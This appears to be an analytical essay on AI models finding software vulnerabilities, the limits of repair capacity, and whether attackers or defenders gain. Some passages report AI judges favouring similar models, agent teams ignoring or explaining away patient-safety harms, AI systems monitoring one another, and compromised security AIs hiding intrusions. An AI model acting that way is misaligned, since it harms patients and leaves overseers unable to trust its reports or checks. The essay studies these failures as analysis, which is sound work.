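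Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

For finding flaws, though, it matters more whether two reviewers fail on the same items than whether they fail in the same way. A reviewer who overlooks a vulnerability gives no wrong answer to compare. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure that takes in both:

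similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models choose the same answer, given the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. The score corrects for expected agreement because accurate models often give the same answer even if their mistakes have nothing in common. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

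Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models in the same band from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Errors in the answer key could explain some of the trend in both studies. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake, and these questions make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes as models improve. The models in these studies were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Finally, a multiple-choice test gives every model the same questions, whereas a model searching a large program has to choose where to look, which gives it more room to differ from others.

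The results bear more directly on AI oversight, where one model often judges the answers of another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers without access to the answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this, since models similar to an accurate judge tend to be accurate themselves, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers accounted for it. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate by ten percentage points.

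Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Using a judge from a different company than the model it judges reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Three lists of flaws with little in common

Tests on real code suggest that models differ much more in what they find. In November 2026 the security company Echo published a comparison of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Each model searched the same three open-source projects with the same harness. The models first raised 446 potential findings, according to Echo's announcement (*Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities*, IT Business Net, 2026). Echo cut these to 121 by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour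 and problems that no attacker could reach (Mitchell, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, 2026). Of the 121, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

Echo sells a service that runs several models together, so it has a commercial interest in this result. But one example shows how models can miss a flaw for different reasons. Mythos found that a 512-byte input could crash any service that used a popular package to add files to an archive. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) cites an Echo researcher who said that GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol examined it but was looking for another kind of attack.

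Many false alarms would also produce low overlap, since random errors rarely coincide. Echo tried to exploit the 55 findings that the models had rated high or critical. Thirteen did not work, and another eleven did less damage than reported. At Palo Alto Networks, a security company that uses similar models, about 30 percent of findings were false, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). But false alarms can't explain most of Echo's result. If 13 in 55 of all the findings were false, and only one model had reported each false one, 71 of the 92 real findings would still have been reported by only one model.

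Agreement between the models was not a good sign that a finding was real, either. Echo's filter rejected seven of the eight original findings that all three models had raised. The sample is small, but the result fits the evidence from multiple-choice tests that models often make the same mistakes.

A more serious alternative explanation is that many flaws remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If few do, the population is probably large. Suppose that Echo's three projects contained 288 flaws and that each model independently had a one in six chance of finding each flaw. On average, 100 flaws would be found by only one model, 20 by exactly two, and 1.3 by all three, which matches Echo's counts almost exactly. About 167 flaws would remain unfound.

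So reviewers with no special strengths could have produced these lists if each found only a small share of the flaws. Other tests suggest that a share that small is plausible. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that Mythos found 13.9 percent of a set of known flaws of one type, and that the best model working without extra tools found 38.2 percent. The figure of 288 is only an illustration. The real number would be higher if some flaws are easier than others for every model, and lower if the models specialise in different flaws or if many findings are false.

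Echo ran each model only once per project, so it cannot separate the effect of changing the model from the variation between runs of the same model. When one model scanned Pillow ten times, a second scan repeated about three-quarters of the first scan's findings. In Echo's test, a second model repeated on average only about 16 percent of another's. The comparison is rough because the software, harness and filtering all differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that changing the model adds more variety than repeating a run.

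Other comparisons support this. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes four models that each found different classes of vulnerability in two programs, and even a much smaller model contributed additional findings. The News International's *No single AI model wins at vulnerability detection* (2026) describes a study of 11 models in which none was reliably the best across different types of code. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports a test on a flaw in OpenBSD. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three and might have kept failing with more runs.

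Running the same model again can still find vulnerabilities it missed the first time. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test by the security company Aikido in which ten models each made three runs searching for 32 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. For most models, the three runs together found substantially more than a single run did.

Variety also has limits when none of the reviewers is capable enough. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models, from several developers, on two flaws that Mythos Preview, a more capable model, had found. All five missed both flaws until the testers gave them hints that nearly revealed the answer. This favours the intelligence claim over the numbers claim, at least for flaws this hard.

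### When each agent leaves the check to another

Reviewers who could find a flaw may not look for it if they think somebody else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In the survival formula, p then falls as n rises. For example, one reviewer working alone might have a 50 percent chance of finding a flaw. If ten reviewers each make a tenth of that effort and each have a 5 percent chance, together they have a 40 percent chance.

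*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in agents built on five Claude models. It compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, made up of a project manager and eight programmers who were each responsible for one part of the work. In the first task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

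With Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but one to five points for the two weakest models. In the second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and how a model behaves when working alone doesn't predict how a team will behave.

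The researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview did all three less often in teams than alone. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job, and when they saw a problem they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. Once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. In the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the difference, and did so consistently only for Opus 4.7.

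Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't either. In the sepsis task, a group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

Teams did best when one programmer was named safety lead, with permission to change any file, and the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required. In the sepsis task, this combination brought teams of all five models back to the level of a single agent. In the news task, it did so for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams still fell 8 points short. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious, and the lead made sure somebody tested the whole program.

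These teams were building software, not searching it for vulnerabilities, and all the models came from one company. A harness like Mozilla's also avoids much of the problem, because each copy searches a different file. But a flaw that arises from how two files interact could still fall outside every copy's assignment.

### Several AI systems as a safeguard

The same reasoning applies to the idea of making advanced AI safe by running several systems that monitor one another. Suppose each system has a 1 percent chance of trying to do serious harm. If the causes are independent, the chance that three systems all try is one in a million. If there is also a 0.1 percent chance of a training fault that makes all three try, the probability rises to about one in a thousand, and adding a hundred more systems with the same training would barely reduce it.

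This calculation also assumes that one well-behaved system can stop the rest. If a single bad system can do the damage before the others react, adding systems raises the risk. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one tries to do harm is almost 10 percent.

Redundancy therefore helps only if the systems fail for different reasons and the working ones can notice and stop a faulty one in time. It may help less as AI advances, because more capable systems could act faster and, if the trend in the multiple-choice tests continues, will share more of their mistakes. Using systems from different developers is safer than using copies, but two companies can still sell systems that make almost identical mistakes, as Google and Writer did.

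## Whether found flaws get repaired

Finding a flaw protects nobody until people act on it. Somebody has to triage the report, deciding whether it is true and how serious the flaw is. Developers then work out the cause, write a patch and publish a new version, which users have to install. Raymond's law covers characterising the problem and finding a fix that is "obvious to someone", but not triage, release or installation. Those three steps mattered less when reports came slowly enough for a small core of developers to read them all.

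### From the report to the user's machine

Understanding the problem accounted for little of the delay in releasing a fix for the serious HTTP/2 flaw in curl. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes that the security team confirmed the flaw within hours of receiving the report on 15 September 2026 and immediately decided to bring the next release forward by two weeks. The fixed version still came out 29 days after the report, on 14 October. The team didn't want to make new mistakes by hurrying, and it used the time to fix 21 other vulnerabilities.

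Routine reports also take a lot of work, even when the fix is obvious. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) says that for each one he checks the claim, judges its importance, writes a patch, finds out when the bug entered the code, writes a public advisory, and discusses all this with the reporter and his colleagues.

After a fix is released, it still has to reach users. A large US power company found an old copy of curl's library in a Windows system folder and asked the curl project to update it. Stenberg (2026) had to refuse, because thousands of Windows applications use the library and many install their own copy. Only whoever built the copy in the system folder could safely replace it, so the company first had to find out which application it belonged to. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar problem, described by six authors writing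 for a computing society. An application built from many open-source components may need a new release of each component, in sequence, before its own users are safe.

Some machines are especially hard to update. Shane Fry of the security company RunSafe told Fortune (2026) that AI was speeding up the discovery of exploits to a pace that factories, power grids and building systems could not realistically match.

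### Flaws added and flaws removed

Let B be the number of flaws in a program, a the number that developers add each month, and r the share of the existing flaws that people find and repair each month. Then

dB/dt = a − rB

The number of flaws stops changing when a = rB, so it settles at a/r. If developers add 100 flaws each month and repair 5 percent of the existing ones, the number settles at 2,000, whatever it was at the start. Now suppose AI lets developers write code twice as fast, so that they add 200 flaws each month, and also lets them repair 10 percent of the existing ones each month. The number stays at 2,000, though each flaw lasts 10 months on average instead of 20.

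The rate r combines finding and repair, and the slower of the two limits it. Suppose maintainers can fix at most 150 flaws a month. If reviewers find 100 a month, maintainers can fix them all. If better AI raises the number found to 1,000, repairs rise only to 150, and the backlog of known flaws grows by 850 a month. Once reviewers find more than 150 a month, extra discoveries help only by letting maintainers choose the worst flaws to fix first.

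This model assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and equally harmful, and that repairs never break anything.

### When repairs add flaws

In *Microscopic Model of Software Bug Dynamics*, Challet and Le Du dropped the assumption that repairs are harmless. Their model program has many parts, each made of M pieces that either work or are faulty. Users can tell that a part misbehaves but not which piece is faulty. A programmer therefore goes through the whole part, fixing each faulty piece with probability φ and breaking each working piece with probability β.

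If a part has b faulty pieces, the expected number after one repair is (1 − φ)b + β(M − b). This equals b when

b* = βM/(φ + β)

Challet and Le Du print the denominator as 1 + β − φ, which doesn't match their definition of φ. With 20 pieces, φ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, repeated repairs leave about two faulty pieces on average (b* = 2). The part can still become free of bugs by luck. With these numbers, each piece has a 10 percent chance of being faulty after a repair, so about 12 percent of repairs leave all 20 working. Users then have nothing to report, so programmers leave the part alone and it stays free of bugs.

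If users report imaginary bugs and programmers change the code without checking the reports, the changes will sometimes break parts that worked, so the program can't stay free of bugs. For example, one of the 45 AI reports that curl received in November 2026 proposed a fix that would have created a vulnerability.

In simulations, adding users shortened the time needed to remove all the bugs, but only down to a minimum that depended on the number and skill of the programmers. Adding programmers also brought diminishing returns. Releasing new versions more often helped, because users then stopped reporting problems in code that programmers had already changed. The model supports Raymond's advice to release early and often, but it limits the claim that many reviewers make software robust, since more people finding bugs can't make up for a shortage of people who are good at fixing them.

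Challet and Le Du also simulated the growth of Linux, assuming that all new code starts out faulty. With φ = 0.8, the number of bugs per part fell steadily when β was 0.05 but swung widely when β was 0.15. Because Linux is stable, they inferred that its programmers must exceed some minimum level of skill. They had to guess several values, so the simulation is more an illustration than a measurement. But it shows how a modest rise in careless repairs could make a growing program unreliable, even if reviewers found flaws just as quickly.

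### curl's flood of good reports

In 2025 curl's maintainers complained mainly about worthless reports written with AI, which got so bad that they ended the project's bug bounty in early 2026. The reports improved sharply from March. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every security report now involves AI and that 15 to 16 percent describe a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

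If there are four to five times as many reports and about the same share are confirmed as in 2024, the maintainers have four to five times as many vulnerabilities to fix. They can close a worthless report once they recognise it, but a valid one requires all the work on Stenberg's list. He was soon spending almost all his working days on reports.

The project accepted no vulnerability reports during July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Customers with paid support contracts still got full service, but no company bought a contract to get it. Stenberg took this as a sign that commercial users weren't worried. It also suggests that companies won't readily pay for repairs even when the maintainers they depend on report being overloaded.

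Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Over the last few years, more than 90 percent of submissions have quickly turned out to be below high severity. Publishing them lets outsiders help judge the reports and check the fixes, so Raymond's crowd can help with repair as well as discovery. Stenberg also hopes to catch incomplete fixes before release, since many researchers now run AI over each batch of fixes curl announces to look for omissions or similar mistakes. The disadvantage is that attackers can read about a flaw before users can install the fix, which Stenberg accepts only because the flaws are minor.

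### Thousands of reports and hundreds of patches

Anthropic publishes how many vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software and how many get through each stage. Anthropic (2026) calls human triage and review the "rate limiting step".

| Stage | Findings up to 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
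| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

In May, Openwall (2026) quoted an earlier version of these figures, with 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Over the next five months, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 more flaws. The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

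Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes its programme for finding flaws with Mythos Preview, gave several reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers usually get to fix a flaw, and Anthropic could miss fixes that maintainers made unannounced. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The 90-day period explains much less of the gap by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

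Some of the unpatched flaws may not deserve urgent work. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent of the same flaws that severely. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed list showed 202 fixed flaws, although its summary listed 421. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic would not release the details.

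The outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, while only five of the 45 reports in curl's November batch were vulnerabilities. These results differ less than they seem to, because most of the other curl reports were real bugs, and the firms' figure includes flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. So the models' reports usually identify real flaws, but people still have to judge how much each one matters.

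### Microsoft and Ubuntu

Microsoft has far more money and staff than a volunteer project, but it also struggled to keep up. ProPublica reviewed a recording of a mid-May 2026 meeting where engineers discussed the flaws that Mythos Preview was finding in Microsoft's products. In April the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. It had also found hundreds of critical or important bugs in other popular products, and most were still unpatched. Managers urged their teams to hurry because they expected others to have similar tools by the end of May.

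Microsoft planned to fix SharePoint's critical bugs first, turn to the important ones in August, and then start on about 300 moderate ones. Vinh Nguyen, an adviser to Anthropic and former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, thinks this order may underestimate the danger of the flaws left for later, because an attacker can combine several minor ones into a serious attack. Microsoft replied that it had long considered such combinations when assessing risk.

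Microsoft released patches for more than 200 bugs in June and more than 600 in July. A well-funded company can therefore greatly increase its rate of repair within months, though Microsoft would not tell ProPublica how many of the bugs discussed at the meeting it had fixed.

Canonical, the company behind the Linux distribution Ubuntu, has shortened the wait between a finished patch and its release. It used to release kernel updates on a four-week cycle, with separate two-week cycles for critical and high-severity fixes, according to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026). Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical announced a move to a single two-week cycle in September 2026. If patches become ready at random times, this cuts the average wait for an ordinary fix from two weeks to one. The wait for more serious fixes changes little, because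 they already had a two-week cycle.

Canonical also aims to offer a workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's publication, where a safe one exists. In the spring, a flaw called Copy Fail let an ordinary user take control of a Linux machine. While the patched kernels were still in preparation, Canonical released an update that switched off the faulty module. This protected users in the meantime, but they lost the module's functions.

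### Whether AI can do the repairs too

Josh Bressers, who writes Open Source Security, thinks disclosure will remain the bottleneck because people have to do the work. He says it has always taken far more work than finding a vulnerability. If AI finds flaws everywhere it looks, he expects millions of CVEs, when the system can't properly handle tens of thousands. A volunteer who receives endless genuine reports can spend all their time on them, ignore them or quit, and Bressers expects many to quit. He doesn't think technology can solve the problem.

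AI can write and test patches as well as find flaws. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems patched 80 percent of the planted flaws they found, up from about two-thirds in the semifinal. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs code, contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Zorz. Companies have patched their own code faster. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that customers of its Claude Security tool had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, compared with 97 known patches from its open-source programme at the time.

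Anthropic attributes this difference largely to ownership. A company can change its own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordination with the person who reported the flaw. The two sets of flaws may also have differed in severity, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the figures suggest that the limit Bressers describes applies more to volunteer projects than to repair in general.

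Passing a test is also easier than repairing a program properly. An automatic check can confirm that the original attack no longer works and that the program still passes its existing tests, but it may miss a similar flaw a few lines away or a change in behaviour that no test covers. In curl's November batch, some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but Stenberg writes that the maintainers more often had to analyse the report and write the fix themselves. When he described the batch, 11 of the 41 real problems had not yet been fixed.

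AI could also take over more of the triage. The outside firms rejected only about 6 percent of the findings they reviewed, so maintainers who skipped this check would receive about one extra false report in every 17. Some maintainers already ask Anthropic to send findings without waiting for outside review. This removes one queue but gives more work to the maintainers, who still have to decide what matters and take responsibility for the change.

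### Whether AI-written code adds flaws faster

Faster repairs won't reduce the number of flaws if developers add new ones just as fast. TFiR, a technology news site, reports that AI tools are bringing outdated and insecure code back into open-source projects. Even if AI-written code were no worse than human code, there would be more of it, and people might review it less carefully.

Some of the best data come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), which covers 802 developers at a company that ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer did double. The total grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped partly by letting automatic review replace human review. Human reviewers also approved about twice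 as many changes without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. This is mildly reassuring about obvious breakage but is little evidence about security. Developers revert a change when they notice that it causes trouble, and a vulnerability usually causes none until somebody attacks it. By this measure, the change that introduced Heartbleed would have counted as a success for more than two years. Developers may also repair a flaw with a new patch instead of reverting the original change. The researchers warn that the measure misses defects, and that developers may have chosen to use AI for safer changes.

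If each change carried the same risk as before, 3.1 times as many changes would add 3.1 times as many flaws. In the earlier example, *a*, the number of flaws added each month, would rise from 100 to 310, and the stock of flaws would settle at 6,200 unless repair sped up too.

Reviewers elsewhere also seem to be looking less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared pull requests up to June 2026 with those from early 2024. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes made with AI and to 46 percent for other changes. Changes made with AI were also less likely to get any human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but weighting the data by contributor removed this gap. Fewer comments could mean the code was better, though the fall for both kinds of change suggests reviewers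 were also short of time.

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the changes they received were low quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' main worry. The category is unhelpful because it combines good AI-written changes with bad human-written ones. But large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews, so having more contributors did not prevent these problems.

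Three-quarters of the maintainers use AI to help vet what they receive. Respondents who use AI estimated that writing code takes them about half as long as before, and reviewing it less than 60 percent as long. If contributors used all the time they saved to write twice as much, and each change took 60 percent as long to review, reviewers would still spend 20 percent more time reviewing than before.

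AI review could help most by stopping flaws before developers merge a change. curl already has AI tools comment on pull requests alongside human reviewers, and Stenberg says the project's code would be worse without the tools. If such tools caught three-quarters of the 100 new flaws a month in the earlier example, the stock of flaws would settle at 500 instead of 2,000, even if the repair rate did not improve. Flaws caught at this stage also need no CVE, advisory or update on users' machines.

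## What happens when attackers have the same intelligence

Attackers can run the same AI models as defenders, often on the same public code. Better models therefore help defenders remove more flaws before an attack, but also help attackers find the remaining ones sooner.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

People argued about a similar problem in open-source software long before AI could find flaws. Supporters said publishing source code helps defenders, and opponents said it helps attackers. Anderson showed in 2002 that the two effects cancel exactly in an idealised model.

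His proof starts from the result that after t hours of testing and repair, a large system fails at a rate of about k/t. Suppose that hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. In t hours, the defenders then find only what they would have found in t/λ hours with the source code, so they leave more flaws behind. An attacker with the source code would find these at a rate of kλ/t. But the real attacker doesn't have it either and works λ times more slowly, so the rate is again k/t.

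The same reasoning applies to anything that makes all flaws easier to find by the same factor for both sides, including an AI model that both can use. It assumes that a system has many independent flaws, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately.

Anderson later listed more than a dozen ways real systems depart from these assumptions. One is that evaluators paid by the vendor rarely search as hard as motivated attackers. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, worked hard to break the encryption.

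Flaws may also have a common cause. A single change to a compiler might then remove many of them, which helps defenders. But related flaws can also make a system brittle. For years few outsiders had looked at the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

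### A million flaws and two searchers

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives an example that is much worse for defenders. A product has a million flaws, and each takes an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker with a day job searches for 1,000 hours. A defender with the source code and a large staff tests for 10 million hours.

The attacker expects to find one flaw. The defender finds about 10,000, but that is only 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's flaw. (Anderson printed 100,000 flaws and 10 percent, which don't follow from his own figures.) He concluded that even an attacker with very moderate resources can break anything large and complex.

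Now suppose that AI makes both of them m times faster. If the defender searches first and repairs everything they find, the attacker can expect to find this many unpatched flaws:

m · e^(−m/100)

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, patched or not. The second is the chance that the defender has missed any given one of them. The table also shows what happens if one side improves more than the other.

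| | Defender as before | Defender 100 times faster | Defender 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker as before | 1 | 0.4 | 0.00005 |
| Attacker 100 times faster | 99 | 37 | 0.005 |
| Attacker 1,000 times faster | 990 | 368 | 0.05 |

In this example, equal gains in speed help the attacker at first and the defender later. If both become 100 times faster, the attacker expects to find 37 unpatched flaws instead of one, which is the peak. The number falls below one again when both are about 650 times faster, and at 1,000 times it is 0.05, so he probably finds nothing. At first the defender has found so few flaws that doubling the defender's speed barely changes how many are left, while doubling the attacker's speed doubles what he finds. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, another doubling removes nearly all of the rest.

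### Relaxing the assumptions

The early advantage for attackers depends on all the flaws being equally hard to find. Suppose instead that difficulty follows the k/ε spread that Adams's data suggested, with about as many flaws in each tenfold band of difficulty as in the next. If the attacker searches for a hours and the defender for D hours, the attacker expects to find

∫ (k/ε) · e^(−εmD) · (1 − e^(−εma)) dε = k · ln(1 + a/D) ≈ k · a/D

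unpatched flaws. The improvement m has disappeared, as Anderson's theorem predicts. With about 23,000 flaws in each band, the attacker expects about one unpatched flaw today and about one after both sides become 1,000 times faster. The defender clears the easier bands, and the attacker becomes able to search the harder ones. This continues until both sides reach the hardest flaws in the program, after which the defender pulls ahead. The scans of Firefox and Linux up to December 2026 gave no sign that those programs are near that point.

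The defender's eventual win depends even more on instant repair. In the original example, a defender who is 1,000 times faster has to fix almost all of the million flaws. If 1 percent of the fixes never reach a machine, the attacker expects to find about 10 unpatched flaws on it instead of 0.05. If both sides become ten times faster, he expects about 100, because he finds more flaws and the same share of them is unpatched. At the original speeds, he can also expect to find about 10 if developers add 10,000 flaws in new code after the defender has finished searching.

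The defender also needs to search first. Suppose both sides get the thousandfold improvement on the same day and spread their hours evenly over a year. The defender still finds nearly every flaw by the end of the year, but the attacker finds about 100 before the defender, mostly in the first few months. This is a strong argument for giving defenders access to a new model before attackers can use it.

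### How often two people find the same flaw

Finding and fixing a flaw stops an attacker only if he would have found the same one. If he would have found 1,000 flaws, the defender must fix 99.9 percent of them first to leave him only one. The chance that someone else independently finds a given flaw is called the rediscovery rate. It also matters to governments that keep vulnerabilities secret to use for spying, because keeping a flaw secret puts fewer people at risk if rediscovery is rare.

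Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated the rediscovery rate by counting how often two different parties reported the same vulnerability in a set of more than 2,600. Andy Ozment had earlier looked for Microsoft security bulletins that credited more than one discoverer. The think tank RAND started from a collection of secret zero-days and checked how many had become public, according to CyberScoop.

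| Vulnerabilities studied | Share found by somebody else |
|---|---|
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 (Ozment) | just under 8% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 (Herr and colleagues) | 10.8% |
| Firefox (Herr and colleagues) | 14% |
| Android, 2016–2017 (Herr and colleagues) | 21.9% |
| RAND's secret zero-days, after 90 days | 0.87% |
| The same, after one year | 5.7% |
| The same, after 14 years | 40% |

The overall rediscovery rate in *Taking Stock* was 12.7 percent. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Duplicate reports probably understate the rate, because people stop looking for a flaw once developers fix it. In Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. RAND's collection is small and may be unusual. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also points out that a flaw becoming public is not the same as an adversary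 finding it in secret. RAND put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years, but Brown, of the zero-day supplier Exodus, told Motherboard that in his experience it was closer to one year.

A leak of the US National Security Agency's hacking tools gives some evidence of how often different groups secretly find the same vulnerability. Someone else had already found and used one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, and the affected software's developers had patched it. Herr and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from that 20 percent rate, because nobody outside the agency knows how the five compare with the other vulnerabilities it holds.

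All of these figures predate AI models that can find many flaws. If attackers and defenders use the same few models, rediscovery should become much more common. Echo's comparison of three models and the repeated scans of Pillow suggest that a defender who scans once and fixes everything found might remove three-quarters of the flaws an attacker would find with the same model, but only a sixth of those the attacker would find with a different one.

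Shared blind spots matter less when attackers rely on the same model as defenders. The flaws remain in the software, but the attackers will probably miss them too. Defenders therefore have good reason to run every model that attackers are likely to use, including weaker ones. They remain exposed to an attacker with a better model or a human expert who finds flaws the models miss.

### The case that defenders will win

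Socher argues that cheap intelligence removes the attacker's traditional advantage of needing only one way in while the defender must close them all. If a system has a large but finite number of possible attacks, N, and guarding against each one costs c, a defender with budget B can guard against B/c of them. As c falls, B/c eventually exceeds N. The defender can then guard against every attack, so it doesn't matter if attacks are cheaper than defences.

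$10 million would cover about 7,800 flaws at the price of OpenAI's Linux run, about $1,280 per flaw, and a million flaws at $10 each. Socher adds that defenders usually have more money than attackers. He also says that if both sides use similar open models, defenders can predict attacks by running the models themselves. He accepts that the argument fails if the number of possible attacks is infinite or if costs fall only for attackers.

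His strongest assumption is that c consists mostly of the cost of intelligence. That is plausible for finding a flaw and writing a patch. But somebody has to test the patch and install it on every machine, and cheaper AI may not reduce those costs nearly as fast. N also grows whenever developers add code.

Shlegeris's argument in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* doesn't depend on removing every flaw. It concerns employees who misuse their access and outsiders who take over an employee's account. Organisations already know how to limit the damage such people can do, but the measures take too much work for human staff.

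For example, an AI could check every command employees give a computer, block the most suspicious ones and send others for review. It could also carry out sensitive tasks itself. Employees would describe what they need in plain English and would no longer have the power to do it directly. AI could write the long lists of exact permissions that few organisations bother to maintain, and investigate every suspicious event, whereas people have time for only a few.

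A spy might fool such an AI after a hundred attempts, but a failed first attempt could get him caught. Shlegeris thinks these measures could make it much harder for insiders to steal large amounts of data, though he is very unsure whether they would radically reduce overall risk. Readers objected that an AI can monitor only what an organisation records, and that many organisations don't record important data because there is too much of it. They also said that employees resist permissions that force them to change how they work. One reader warned that attackers would try to take over the security AIs, which could then hide the intrusion and accuse the employees who noticed it.

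Defenders also don't have to make a system perfect. According to *The worst truism in information security*, they win when breaking in costs more than it is worth. They can raise the cost by making an attacker get through several barriers. If he has a 10 percent chance of getting through each of three independent barriers, his chance of getting through all three is one in a thousand. Cheap AI weakens this defense too, since it lets him try more often and on more targets.

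### The case that attackers will gain

The simplest objection is that users install patches slowly, while attackers can learn from each patch where the flaw was. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, questioned whether searching for vulnerabilities is worthwhile. He found that discovery was reducing the number of remaining flaws very slowly. In Anderson's summary of the argument, fixing a few flaws out of a huge number barely protects the people who install the patches and makes everyone else trivially easy to attack.

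Ozment later found evidence that the rate of discovering flaws in OpenBSD was falling, which suggests that earlier searching had left fewer to find. He also found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently find the same flaws. Both findings weaken Rescorla's argument, and AI may weaken it further by greatly increasing the share of flaws that defenders can remove. Rescorla's point about people who don't install patches still stands.

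Hoepman and Jacobs (2008), in *Increased security through open source*, define a system's security by how many vulnerabilities it has and how severe they are, and its exposure by how likely a successful attack is. Publishing source code adds no vulnerabilities, but it raises exposure at first because attackers can see the existing ones. Better AI in attackers' hands raises exposure in the same way. Hoepman and Jacobs expect security to improve later after publication, as more people find and fix flaws, but they exclude devices whose software is hard to update, because for those the improvement may never come.

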